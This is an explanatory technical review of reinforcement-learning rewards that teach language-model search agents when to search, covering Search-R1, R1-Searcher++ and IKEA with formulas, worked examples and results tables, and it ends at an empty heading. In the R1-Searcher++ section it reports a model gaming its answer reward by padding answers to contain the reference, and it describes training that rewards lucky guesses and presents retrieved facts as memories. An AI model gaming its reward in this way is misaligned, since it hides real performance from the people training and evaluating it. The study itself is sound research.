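# Rewards that teach search agents to search only when they do not know the answer

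## Why search agents trained only on correct answers come to search every time

A language model stores many facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The facts it can recall without outside help are its parametric knowledge, also called its memory or internal knowledge. This memory does not extend past the end of the training data and covers obscure people and places poorly, so developers connect models to search engines. A search agent is a language model that can issue search queries while it reasons and read the results before it answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the older practice of retrieval-augmented generation, where a program typically searches once and pastes the results into the prompt for the model to answer from.

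A search agent must decide when to search. Many agents learn this through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. In the simplest version, only a correct final answer counts as success. Agents trained this way tend to search for everything, including facts they already know. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to correct this habit by adding a reward for answering from memory when the model knows the answer and searching when it does not. It is less clear whether such rewards teach a model to judge its own memory or only encourage it to answer from memory more often.

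### How a search agent works and learns

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the design that much later work starts from. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely adopted baseline of its type. The prompt tells the model to reason first, then to search if it finds that it lacks some knowledge and otherwise to answer directly, with no limit on the number of searches. A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, from the prompt to the final answer.

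1. The model writes out some reasoning.
2. If it chooses to search, it writes a query between two markers. A program detects the closing marker, pauses the model and sends the query to a search engine, which in these experiments covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.
3. The program pastes the three best-matching passages into the text, and the model resumes reasoning with the passages in view.
4. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or uses up a budget of four actions.

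In an example from Jin and colleagues, the agent is asked where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. Its first search found Britney Spears, and its second found her birthplace, McComb, Mississippi. The agent then ran a third search, on the location of McComb, before giving the answer it already had.

Training scores each rollout with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Search-R1 uses exact match (EM), which is 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer after normalising case and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Searching does not directly change the reward, whether or not the query was needed. The training update then raises or lowers the probability of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the rollout. It skips, or masks, the retrieved passages because the model did not write them. A version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with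 seven billion parameters, averaged 43.1% EM over seven sets of questions with this masking and 34.3% without it.

To decide which rollouts deserve a higher probability, the training algorithm needs a standard of comparison. Jin and colleagues mostly used an algorithm called PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward. They also tested GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which has since become the usual choice for search agents. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same question and compares them with one another. The group-relative advantage of rollout *i* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

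A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes the behaviour in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. In a hypothetical group of five rollouts on a question that the model half remembers, three are correct, so the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49.

| Rollout | Searches | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
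| A | 0 | correct | 1 | +0.82 |
| B | 1 | correct | 1 | +0.82 |
| C | 3 | correct | 1 | +0.82 |
| D | 0 | wrong | 0 | −1.22 |
| E | 0 | wrong | 0 | −1.22 |

Rollouts A, B and C get the same credit, although one needed no search and another made three. Credit averages +0.82 for the rollouts that searched and −0.54 for those that relied on memory, so on this question the update pushes the model towards searching.

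### The two errors

An agent may or may not be able to answer a question from memory, and it may or may not search. An outcome reward affects the four resulting combinations very unevenly.

| | Memory suffices | Memory is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers from memory** | Right decision; reward 1 | Under-search; reward 0, barring a lucky guess |
| **Searches** | Over-search; reward usually still 1 | Right decision; reward 1 if the search finds the answer |

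Under-search is answering from memory when the memory is wrong or missing. Over-search is searching when parametric knowledge, or evidence already found, is enough. The third search in the perfume example counts as over-search. Jin and colleagues describe it more favorably, as the model verifying its own conclusion, and such a check could be valuable if it sometimes caught a mistake. But the outcome reward doesn't penalize searches, so it gives the agent no reason to consider whether the check is worth another search.

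The line between the table's two columns is the knowledge boundary, which separates the questions a model can answer using its parametric knowledge from those it cannot. The boundary differs between models and can move during training, because training can change what a model recalls. It is also less sharp than the table suggests. A model that answers the same question eight times without search may be right three times. Its solve rate on that question, the share of sampled answers that are correct, is then three in eight, and someone has to decide whether that counts as knowing the answer.

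A model is calibrated when its confidence, or the confidence it acts with, matches how often it is right. A search agent acts confident whenever it answers without searching. An agent that answers a hundred questions this way has good grounds for skipping the search if it gets 95 right, but is overconfident if it gets only 60 right. An agent that searches every time avoids this kind of overconfidence only because it never answers from memory, so its decisions to search don't show what it knows.

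### Why the reward favours constant searching

Search helps on average. Jin and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-7B model by reinforcement learning with and without a search engine, and it averaged 43.1% EM with search and 27.6% without. Early in training, a rollout that includes a search is therefore more likely to earn a reward than one that does not, so the algorithm reinforces searching.

Questions that a model knows well do not teach it to stop searching. If all five rollouts on a question are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, whether or not the rollouts searched. The pressure to search comes from questions the model half knows or does not know, and a habit formed on those questions can spread to the ones it knows well because their rewards do not counteract it.

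Zhao and colleagues found a related problem when they audited their 9,000 training questions. For 3,321 of them, the supporting documents were missing from the copy of Wikipedia the agent could search. The agent trained with Search-R1's reward still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. On 831, every rollout was correct, so they provided no training signal. On the other 866, some rollouts succeeded and others failed. The successes were probably answers from memory, but the reward also reinforced any searches in those rollouts.

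The outcome reward does discourage some bad searches. When misleading passages turn a right answer into a wrong one, the rollout loses its reward, and training makes such searches less likely. Jin and colleagues suspect that something like this happened when they gave the agent five passages per search instead of three. Average EM fell from 43.1% to 40.0%, and they suggest that irrelevant passages may make a model less likely to use what it retrieves. But the reward penalizes only searches that lead to a wrong answer, not those that merely repeat what the model already knew.

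### How far the drift goes

Jin and colleagues reported that Search-R1 made more searches as training went on. Lin and colleagues list it among the systems that teach a model to call a search engine "only when necessary", which fairly describes its prompt but does not match what later groups measured.

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on an outcome reward before proposing their own remedy. By step 50, the agent had come to search in almost every rollout. It also got worse at stopping, as the share of searches made after it had already found sufficient evidence kept rising, to about half.

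Tang and colleagues then tested trained agents on questions that the model could answer without searching. Three models trained with GRPO on the outcome reward alone searched on 100% of them. Over all test questions, these models averaged between 2.2 and 2.9 searches per question. On TriviaQA, the trained agent made 2.26 searches per question, although an untrained Qwen2.5-7B got 55.7% right without searching. Search-R1 did a little better, searching on 82.8% of the questions that needed no search.

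In the same tests, one agent learned by imitating the model's own correct rollouts, sampled both with and without search. It searched needlessly on 52.5% of the answerable questions. Access to a search engine evidently produces a fair amount of over-search by itself, and reinforcement learning on outcomes seems to add a lot more. StepSearch and HiPRAG, which reward individual steps partly to cut wasted searches, still searched needlessly on 99.9% and 100% of the answerable questions.

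Tang and colleagues report two redundancy rates that measure different things. During training, about half of all searches were redundant, meaning that the agent already had sufficient evidence when it made them. On the test questions, the rate for outcome-trained agents was only 13% to 16%, but there a search counted as redundant when the model's own answer to the query agreed with the retrieved passages. An agent can go on searching too long without meeting that second condition, so the two rates don't contradict each other.

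Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, followed individual questions through training, which rules out the possibility that the agent searched more only because it had begun to solve harder ones. They took questions that a Qwen3-4B agent answered correctly at step 20 with zero, one or two searches, and checked the same questions again at step 240. The number of searches had grown substantially in all three groups. Some answers were still correct but took more searches. Others had become wrong, which Chen and colleagues attribute to noisy search results. Across a whole training batch, searches rose less sharply, from about 320 to over 370 by step 300.

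Both groups were proposing a fix, so they had some interest in showing that the problem was serious. Both also worked with models of three to seven billion parameters searching Wikipedia, and the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere. Its direction is hard to doubt, because searches also rose during Search-R1's own training run, and Jin and colleagues had presented that rise as the agent learning to use its tool rather than as a problem.

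### Larger models, and what needless searches cost

Larger models also over-search, but less severely. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) took questions that six models had handled correctly and cut each model's sequence of searches short to find the fewest that still gave a correct response. The models had averaged 0.62 searches when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of 70.5%. The excess ranged from 43% for Mistral-Small-24B to 85% for Llama-3.3-70B. These models averaged less than one search per question, while the small trained agents searched constantly, but the figures are not directly comparable because half of the benchmark's questions have no answer.

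*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports a similar pattern for tools in general, with an average of 0.93 tool calls on simple problems, barely fewer than on complex ones. Models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers called tools 65% more often than other open models, while leading commercial models called them least. These comparisons are between different models, so they support the training explanation only loosely.

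The most obvious drawback of searching every time is the money and time it takes. Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini make up to 19 searches per question and measured the cost per correct response in a unit that combines text read, text written and search fees. Overall accuracy rose from 57.4% with no search to 60.9% with a limit of three searches, then stopped improving. The cost per correct response kept rising, from about 720 units with no search to about 9,100 at the highest limit. Across nine models, search also reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models rightly declined to answer, from 54.7% to 47.7%.

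A needless search can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In one case from Chen and colleagues, the agent needed Arline Burks Gant's date of death. The search engine returned passages about Barbara Stoddard Burks, and the agent answered wrongly after treating the two as possibly the same person. With search switched off, the same model gave the correct date. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found the same problem in much stronger models. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 questions with unreliable search results. When a model that had been right without search received a misleading result, it abandoned its correct answer 33% to 40% of the time. The sample is small (for Sonnet 5 the plausible range is 14% to 55%), but even 14% would be a real loss on questions the model could already answer.

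Asking a model to search less does not work well. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), models that knew the price of a search and their remaining budget did not reliably search less as the price rose. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that when models made fewer tool calls, they cut the wrong ones. For one small model, each call saved on a hard task lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much as a call saved on an easy one.

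Applying the same penalty to every search during training is not enough either. When Tang and colleagues tried this, searches dropped sharply, accuracy fell below that of the agent trained on outcomes alone, and training collapsed at around step 250. The penalty had discouraged necessary searches as well as unnecessary ones. To penalize only the unnecessary ones, a training method must first determine which questions the model can answer without searching.

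## R1-Searcher++: a bonus for the correct answer with the fewest searches

*R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an early method, compares an agent's rollouts on the same question and gives a bonus to the correct ones that searched least, so it doesn't have to determine directly whether the agent needed to search. If one rollout reached the right answer with one search and another used three, the two extra searches were presumably unnecessary. The group had previously built R1-Searcher, an agent trained on outcomes, and wanted to correct its tendency to rely on search. In November 2025 Song and colleagues published a revised version of the paper as *Smart-Searcher*, with the same method and some further detail.

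### Marking what the model recalls and what it looks up

R1-Searcher++ prompts the model to break a question into sub-questions and choose one of two tools for each. The model can write what it remembers between one pair of markers or a search query between another. It should use its own knowledge first and search only when that knowledge is insufficient, possibly out of date or in need of checking. The markers show which facts in a rollout came from memory and which came from the search engine.

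Song and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which US president was in office in the year of Citibank's founding. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B, working from memory, dated the founding to 1818 and named John Quincy Adams, who was not president in 1818 either. An agent trained on outcomes found the right answer, James Madison, but took three searches. It looked up the founding year, then searched for the whole question and got nothing useful, then looked up the president in 1812. The R1-Searcher++ agent searched only for the founding year, 1812, and recalled that Madison was president then.

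In another example from Song and colleagues, the split between what the agent knows and what it searches for is less clear. The agent needed the birth date of the person the Hubble Space Telescope is named after. It wrote that the name seemed to honour Hubble but that it was not certain, and searched to make sure. It then searched for Edwin Hubble's date of birth. The paper presents this as a case of resolving ambiguity, but the first search only confirmed what the agent had already guessed.

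### Two stages of training

The first stage mainly teaches the format, using examples from the model itself rather than a stronger one. The model attempts questions under this prompt, and only the attempts that are correct and use both kinds of marker appropriately go into the training set, a procedure called rejection sampling. This produced 805 examples from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two collections of multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. The model then learns to imitate these examples, with the retrieved passages masked as in Search-R1.

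The second stage is reinforcement learning on 8,142 questions from the same two collections, with 16 rollouts per question and at most eight searches per rollout. The algorithm, REINFORCE++, resembles GRPO but normalises rewards across the whole batch, so the weight of a bonus depends partly on the other questions in the batch. Each rollout's reward is the sum of three parts:

R = R_format + R_answer + R_group

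The format reward is 0 if the rollout follows the rules and −2 if it breaks any of them, for example by inventing search results instead of searching. Before any bonus, a correct answer in the wrong format earns −1, which is less than a wrong answer in the right format earns.

The answer reward is 1 if the model's answer contains the reference answer, which is a looser test than exact match. The model soon learned to exploit this by writing longer answers, which were more likely to contain the reference, and it sometimes put its entire response between the answer markers. Song and colleagues therefore gave 0 to any answer of more than ten words. This limit does little harm because the longest reference answer in their data has eight words.

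The group reward is the new part. For rollout *i*, which made t_i searches:

R_group = min(2σ², η) if the answer is correct and t_i = t_min; otherwise 0

Here σ² is the variance of the search counts for the question, t_min is the smallest number of searches in any correct rollout, and η is a cap, set at 2 in the appendix. Suppose four rollouts are all correct and make 0, 2, 2 and 4 searches. The mean is 2, and the squared differences from it are 4, 0, 0 and 4, so the variance is 8/4 = 2. The uncapped bonus is twice the variance, or 4, and the cap reduces it to 2. The rollout with no searches gets a total reward of 3, and the other three get 1 each.

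The paper leaves two details of this calculation unclear. The formula applies the cap to the bonus, but the appendix describes η as a limit on the variance, which would keep the bonus in this example at 4. The text also describes the spread as being among correct rollouts, while the formula appears to include every rollout.

Song and colleagues tie the bonus to the variance in search counts because, late in training, the rollouts on a question tend to make the same number of searches. A fixed bonus would then go to all the correct rollouts and no longer favour those that searched less. This reason is only partly convincing, because when all the counts are equal the variance is zero and the bonus disappears, so the agent still has no incentive to search less. Tying the bonus to the variance does at least prevent a uniform habit, such as three searches every time, from earning a bonus.

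### What a lucky guess earns

R1-Searcher++ has no knowledge label, which would mark a question during training as inside or outside the model's knowledge boundary. Its only evidence about what the model knows is the smallest number of searches that led to a correct answer. A single correct answer without a search sets that minimum to zero, even if every other attempt from memory was wrong. Sun, Wu and Mao (2026) point out in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* that such an answer may come from reliable knowledge or a lucky guess.

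In one of the paper's examples, the agent matched the reference answer by luck. It was asked whether Miller v. California or Gates v. Collier came to court first. It answered entirely from memory, dating Miller to 1968 and Gates to 1972, and chose Miller, the reference answer. But the Supreme Court decided Miller in 1973, and with that date the same reasoning would have led the agent to choose Gates and lose the reward. In training, a rollout like this would earn the full answer reward, and also the bonus if some of the other rollouts had searched.

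The bonus is large enough for this to matter. The table below uses the earlier hypothetical group of five rollouts on a question whose answer the model partly remembers. The variance of their search counts is 1.36, and twice that exceeds the cap of 2, so the bonus is 2.

| Rollout | Searches | Answer | Outcome reward only | With group reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | correct | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | correct | 1 | 1 |
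| C | 3 | correct | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | wrong | 0 | 0 |

With the outcome reward alone, the rollouts that searched average 1 because all of them are correct, and those that relied on memory average 0.33 because only one in three is correct. The group reward raises the memory average to 1, so the two kinds of rollout now receive the same average reward.

More generally, suppose the bonus is at its cap and at least one other rollout in the group has answered correctly from memory. If the model's memory is right with probability *p* and searching leads to a correct answer with probability *q*, then answering from memory earns 3*p* on average and searching earns *q*, so answering from memory earns more whenever *p* is greater than *q*/3. For example, if searching leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, the agent earns more on average by answering from memory whenever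 its memory is right more than 30% of the time.

The bonus is often much smaller than this. If 15 of 16 rollouts search once and the other answers correctly from memory, the variance is about 0.06 and the bonus about 0.12. The incentive to guess is strongest when an agent's rollouts vary widely in how often they search. It disappears on questions the model never answers correctly from memory, because wrong answers get no bonus. The group reward is therefore safer than a penalty on every search, but it can still encourage guessing on questions the model only sometimes answers correctly from memory.

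### Turning search results into memories

The method also tries to increase what the model knows. During reinforcement learning, a second model, the rewriter, converts successful searches into examples of recall:

1. The training program takes a correct rollout and extracts the passages that the agent retrieved.
2. The rewriter reads the question and the passages, then writes out a solution that makes no searches and presents each fact as something it remembers. Its prompt forbids any hint that the information came from outside.
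3. The program keeps the rewritten solution only if its final answer is correct.
4. The agent trains to reproduce the solution from the question alone, without seeing the passages.

In one example from Song and colleagues, the original rollout searched for Germany's fourth-largest city and then for the original name of Cologne. The rewritten version instead states both answers as if from memory, saying that the city is Cologne and that the Romans called it Colonia Claudia Ara Agrippinensium.

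The memorisation loss, L_M, is the average negative log-probability that the agent assigns to the tokens of these rewritten solutions, so lowering it makes them more likely. The full training loss is

L = −J + 0.1 × L_M

where J is the reinforcement learning objective. The small weight of 0.1 keeps memorisation from dominating and teaching the agent to ignore the search engine.

If memorisation works, the agent may later be able to answer questions without searching that it had to search for early in training. To test this, Song and colleagues compared 200 HotpotQA questions used in training with 200 that were not. R1-Searcher++ averaged 1.04 searches on the training questions and 1.44 on the others, whereas R1-Searcher averaged about 2.2 on both. They conclude that R1-Searcher++ had turned retrieved facts into internal knowledge.

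However, the group reward could produce the same pattern, because it had encouraged the agent to search less on those same training questions. Testing an agent trained with the group reward but without the memorisation loss would have separated the two effects, but the comparison does not include one. The accuracy results don't separate them either, because the new agent was 6.3 points more accurate on the training questions than on the others, while the gap was 6.8 points for R1-Searcher, which has no memorisation loss.

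Memorisation may make the agent readier to answer from memory without making it more reliable. The rewritten solutions teach it both a fact and a confident way of stating that fact as a memory, and it may learn the confident manner without retaining the fact. Song and colleagues justify the loss partly by assuming that everything the search engine returns is correct. The check on the final answer removes some bad examples, but a wrong fact can still lead to a right answer, as the Miller case shows.

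### Fewer searches, and roughly the same accuracy

Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 1,625 multi-hop questions, with a search engine that retrieved from a 2019 copy of Wikipedia. The test set had 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and all 125 from Bamboogle. The model was not trained on MuSiQue or Bamboogle. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer matched the reference.

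| Agent | Searches per question | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 3.42 | 48.6% |
| R1-Searcher | 2.30 | 52.9% |
| R1-Searcher++ | 1.61 | 55.2% |

R1-Searcher++ made 30% fewer searches than its predecessor, R1-Searcher, and 53% fewer than Search-R1. Its gain in accuracy over R1-Searcher is less certain. In total, R1-Searcher++ answered 881 questions correctly and R1-Searcher 853, a difference that could easily be chance. On F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, the paper reports averages of 45.3 for R1-Searcher++ and 45.6 for R1-Searcher. Those averages seem to be wrong, because the paper's scores for the four tests average 53.7 and 54.5, but the two agents are close either way.

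R1-Searcher++ was also slightly more accurate in a later comparison. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracy over seven tests of 62.1% for R1-Searcher++, 60.6% for R1-Searcher and 60.3% for Search-R1, counting an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. Sun and colleagues report the same scores as *HiPRAG* for all three agents on every test, so their table is not separate confirmation.

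How many searches R1-Searcher++ saves depends a good deal on the comparison. Song and colleagues report an average of 1.61 searches for R1-Searcher++ and 2.30 for R1-Searcher. When Sun and colleagues ran their own version of R1-Searcher on the same four collections of multi-hop questions, it averaged about 1.64. Their set-up differed in several ways, including a limit of four searches instead of eight, so this does not show that the two agents search equally often. But it suggests that R1-Searcher's average can change with the set-up.

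R1-Searcher++ also reduced searches by less when Song and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia search with live Google searches. On Bamboogle, it averaged 1.70 searches to R1-Searcher's 1.72, and its judged accuracy was 76.0% to R1-Searcher's 68.8%, a difference of nine questions. On Frames, another set of multi-hop questions, it averaged 1.77 searches to R1-Searcher's 1.86, with accuracies of 39.0% and 38.0% respectively. Search-R1 searched more than either agent on both tests. The reduction may have been smaller because Google often returned what R1-Searcher needed the first time, leaving fewer repeated searches to eliminate.

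### Where the saving came from

Song and colleagues also trained versions of the agent with parts of the method removed and tested them on the two collections that had not supplied training questions.

| Version | Bamboogle: accuracy | Bamboogle: searches | MuSiQue: accuracy | MuSiQue: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.2% | 1.74 | 32.8% | 2.06 |
| No supervised first stage | 56.8% | 1.96 | 31.6% | 2.49 |
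| No reinforcement learning | 45.6% | 0.94 | 19.4% | 1.03 |
| No group reward | 56.8% | 1.91 | 32.4% | 2.37 |
| No memorisation loss | 57.2% | 1.84 | 29.4% | 2.09 |
| Neither group reward nor memorisation loss | 54.4% | 1.92 | 31.2% | 2.40 |

The version without reinforcement learning searched the least, about once per question, and was by far the least accurate, scoring more than 13 points lower on both tests. Song and colleagues attribute this to the model relying too much on its own knowledge, which makes it a clear case of under-search.

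Reinforcement learning therefore began with an agent that searched too little. During training, its number of searches fell slightly, then rose as the agent learned that searching earned more reward, and then levelled off. The group reward appears to have limited this rise. Adding that reward to the rest of the method reduced searches by 9% on Bamboogle and 13% on MuSiQue.

That is much less than the full difference from R1-Searcher, which averaged 2.17 searches on Bamboogle and 2.61 on MuSiQue. Even without the group reward and the memorisation loss, the new agent averaged 1.92 and 2.40. About half of the saving therefore came from something else, perhaps the prompt's instruction to use memory first or the supervised examples that combine recall with search.

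The effects on accuracy are too small to interpret with much confidence. Removing the group reward reduced the number of correct answers by only three on Bamboogle, which has few questions, and by two on MuSiQue. Removing the memorisation loss reduced it by 17 on MuSiQue, the largest effect apart from that of removing reinforcement learning. But removing the group reward as well recovered nine of those answers, which would be odd if both parts reliably improved accuracy. On Bamboogle, removing both reduced accuracy more than removing either one.

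### The missing count of wrong answers from memory

An agent can search less by using what it knows or by guessing more often. Counting the wrong answers it gave without searching would help distinguish the two, but Song and colleagues do not report that count. They do report that R1-Searcher++ averaged 1.41 searches on questions it answered correctly and 1.78 on those it got wrong, and they take the low averages and high accuracy as evidence that it uses its knowledge effectively.

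These averages don't show how often the model answered wrongly without searching. Nearly every wrong answer might have followed one or two searches, or a quarter of them might have involved no search while the rest averaged about 2.4. R1-Searcher and Search-R1 also searched more on questions they got wrong, by similar margins, so the gap is probably due more to those questions being harder than to the group reward.

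Some of the wrong answers may have been guesses. *Search Wisely* (2025) reports that over-search and under-search were both common in R1-Searcher and Search-R1 on the same four collections of questions. Wu and colleagues group R1-Searcher++ with OTC, which *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes as adding a penalty for tool use. They warn that such rewards can teach a model to avoid searches it needs.

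Wu and colleagues tested a version of this concern on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, using a bonus that judges each step of a rollout separately. When they trained an agent without the bonus, a checking model found errors in 47.5% of the steps the agent took without searching. Adding a bonus only for avoiding over-search raised that share to 52.7% and lowered accuracy from 59.3% to 58.8%. When the bonus also covered under-search, the share of faulty steps fell to 38.1% and accuracy rose to 64.1%. These results apply only loosely to R1-Searcher++, because its group reward compares whole rollouts and never goes to a wrong answer. But R1-Searcher++ does not treat under-search as a separate error either, because a wrong answer gets the same zero reward whether or not the agent searched first.

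## IKEA: rewarding memory when the answer is right and search when it is wrong

IKEA, which Ziyang Huang and colleagues released in May 2025, treats under-search as a separate error by giving a wrong answer slightly more reward if the agent searched first. The name stands for Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning Agent, and the agent is meant to use its memory as far as it can and look up the rest. Huang and colleagues try to teach this with a reward that treats right and wrong answers differently, and with a training set that mixes questions the model can and cannot answer from memory.

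### The reward

A rollout in the wrong format earns −1. Any other rollout earns

R = R_answer + R_boundary

R_answer is 1 if the answer is an exact match and 0 otherwise. R_boundary depends on the answer and on *n*, the number of searches:

- correct answer: b × (1 − n / n_max)
- wrong answer without a search: 0
- wrong answer after at least one search: c

The bonus *b* for a correct answer shrinks with each search, and *c* is a small reward for searching but still answering incorrectly. Huang and colleagues set b = 0.6, c = 0.05 and n_max = 3 in their appendix, so each search lowers a correct rollout's reward by 0.2.

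In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the group that wrote the survey) later retrained IKEA with a bonus of 0.2. They attribute that value to the original paper, but its appendix gives 0.6. Perhaps they mistook the amount deducted per search for the whole bonus. The table shows the reward under both values.

| Searches | Correct answer, b = 0.6 | Correct answer, b = 0.2 | Wrong answer |
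|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.07 | 0.05 |

IKEA trains with GRPO on 16 rollouts per question, so the training signal comes from differences in reward within each group. Suppose the model knows an answer well and all 16 rollouts are correct, eight from memory and eight after one search. An outcome reward would give every rollout 1, which provides no training signal. IKEA gives 1.6 to the rollouts from memory and 1.4 to those that searched. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and training discourages the needless search.

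The same arithmetic makes the 0.05 reward for searching when the answer is wrong stronger than it looks. Suppose all 16 rollouts are wrong and half of them searched. The rewards are 0.05 and 0, with a mean and a standard deviation of 0.025, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. An outcome reward gives the same advantages when half the rollouts are right. Because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, a reward of 0.5 for searching would have the same effect on this group.

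The sizes of the constants do matter when a group contains both right and wrong answers. In the earlier hypothetical group of five rollouts, the three correct ones made 0, 1 and 3 searches and would earn 1.6, 1.4 and 1.0. The two wrong answers from memory would earn 0. Answering from memory therefore averages 0.53 and searching averages 1.2, so the update still favours searching on this half-remembered question. The bonus in R1-Searcher++ made the two averages equal. IKEA rewards a lucky guess less than R1-Searcher++ does, but how sure the model must be before answering from memory earns a higher average reward also depends on how often its searches succeed.

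The reward has two weaknesses. The consolation doesn't depend on what the agent searched for, so a pointless query gets the same reward as a good one that happened to find nothing. The boundary reward only compares behaviours that occur in the group. If all 16 rollouts search exactly once, they differ only in whether they are correct, so the agent gets no sign that it could have skipped the search.

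The prompt also encourages the model to answer from memory. It instructs the model to search only when it meets a clear gap or uncertainty in its knowledge, and includes the guidance that "0 is preferable" for the number of searches.

### A training set that is half easy and half hard

Huang and colleagues sample N answers to each candidate question from the model without search. They call the question easy if at least one answer is correct and hard if none is. They take 4,000 easy and 4,000 hard questions from each of two datasets: Natural Questions (NQ), which consists of real search queries, and HotpotQA, which consists of multi-hop questions.

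These labels only set the proportions of easy and hard questions in the training set. The reward doesn't use them, so identical rollouts on an easy question and a hard one earn the same reward. The labels also describe the model as it was before training. In the training run that Tang and colleagues studied, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so an initially even mix may become uneven during training.

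The even mix of easy and hard questions matters because an agent trained on only one kind could do well without learning to tell them apart. On easy questions, answers from memory are often right and then earn the highest reward, while the consolation seldom applies, so the agent could do well by rarely searching. On hard questions, answers from memory almost always earn 0, while searching earns at least 0.05 and sometimes 1.4, so the agent could do well by always searching.

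### What the trained agents do

Huang and colleagues trained four agents, starting from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at three and seven billion parameters. A base model has only learned to continue text, and instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests. They tested the agents on NQ, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and PopQA, a collection of single-fact questions about people, places and works. Each test had 512 easy and 512 hard questions.

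The table averages the instruction-tuned models' results over the four tests. The memory-only agent was trained with reinforcement learning but had no search engine.

| Model | Agent | Easy: EM | Hard: EM | Easy: searches | Hard: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Memory only | 61.4% | 6.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 3B | Search-R1 | 64.1% | 27.7% | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| 3B | IKEA | 70.4% | 26.5% | 1.05 | 1.10 |
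| 7B | Memory only | 64.2% | 9.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | Search-R1 | 61.8% | 28.2% | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7B | IKEA | 70.3% | 29.8% | 0.67 | 1.14 |

IKEA made 35% fewer searches than Search-R1 on the 3B model and 51% fewer on the 7B model. Its overall accuracy was also higher, by 2.5 points on the 3B model and 5.1 points on the 7B model. The accuracy gains were almost entirely on easy questions. On hard questions, the 3B agent did slightly worse than Search-R1 and the 7B agent did slightly better.

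Nearly half of the 5.1-point gain at 7B comes from one subset, the easy 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. Search-R1 scored only 35.4% on them, averaging 2.67 searches per question, while the same model trained without a search engine scored 57.2%. This Search-R1 agent seems to have handled those questions unusually badly, so the overall gain probably overstates IKEA's usual advantage.

An agent that had learned when to search would search much more on hard questions than on easy ones. Only one of the four agents clearly does. The table gives the average number of searches on the easy and then the hard questions of each test.

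| Test | 3B, instruction-tuned | 3B, base | 7B, instruction-tuned | 7B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 1.00 / 1.02 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| PopQA | 1.00 / 1.02 | 1.00 / 1.02 | 0.56 / 1.09 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | 1.04 / 1.13 | 1.05 / 1.14 | 0.60 / 1.20 | 1.01 / 1.08 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1.15 / 1.21 | 1.19 / 1.39 | 0.93 / 1.38 | 1.03 / 1.23 |

The instruction-tuned 7B agent averaged 0.59 searches on easy NQ questions, so it must have answered at least 41% of them from memory. On PopQA and HotpotQA it searched about twice as often on hard questions as on easy ones. The other three agents searched about once on nearly everything. They had learned to stop after one search, where Search-R1 often made two. This saves money but has little to do with knowing what they have in memory. Huang and colleagues conclude more generally that IKEA learns to delineate its own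 knowledge boundary, but the search counts for these three agents don't support that.

Some of the searches on easy questions were worth making. Before any reinforcement learning, the 3B model got only 48% of the easy questions right when asked directly, because a question is labeled easy if just one of N attempts is correct. Even the memory-only agent got only 61%, nine points below IKEA. The labels also don't quite fit the 7B agents, because they came from the instruction-tuned 3B model. This may not matter much, since the 7B memory-only agent still got fewer than one in ten of the hard questions right.

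The 7B agent trained from the base model, which searched about once per question, was more accurate than the instruction-tuned agent, which had learned to skip searches. It scored 51.1% against 50.1% overall, and 37.9% against 32.2% on hard NQ questions. The instruction-tuned agent answered at least 11% of those hard questions from memory, although the 3B model had failed every attempt at them. The two agents started from different models, so skipped searches can't be assumed to explain the whole gap, but hard questions are where one would expect searching too little to reduce accuracy.

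Huang and colleagues also tested FLARE, an older method that needs no training and searches when the model assigns low probability to the words it is about to write. With the 3B model, FLARE averaged 0.31 searches per question and scored 25.9%, slightly below the 26.7% the model scored without search. FLARE searched more on hard questions than on easy ones, so the model's word probabilities evidently carry some information about what it knows. But FLARE searched far too seldom to improve the answers.

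### What happens without each part

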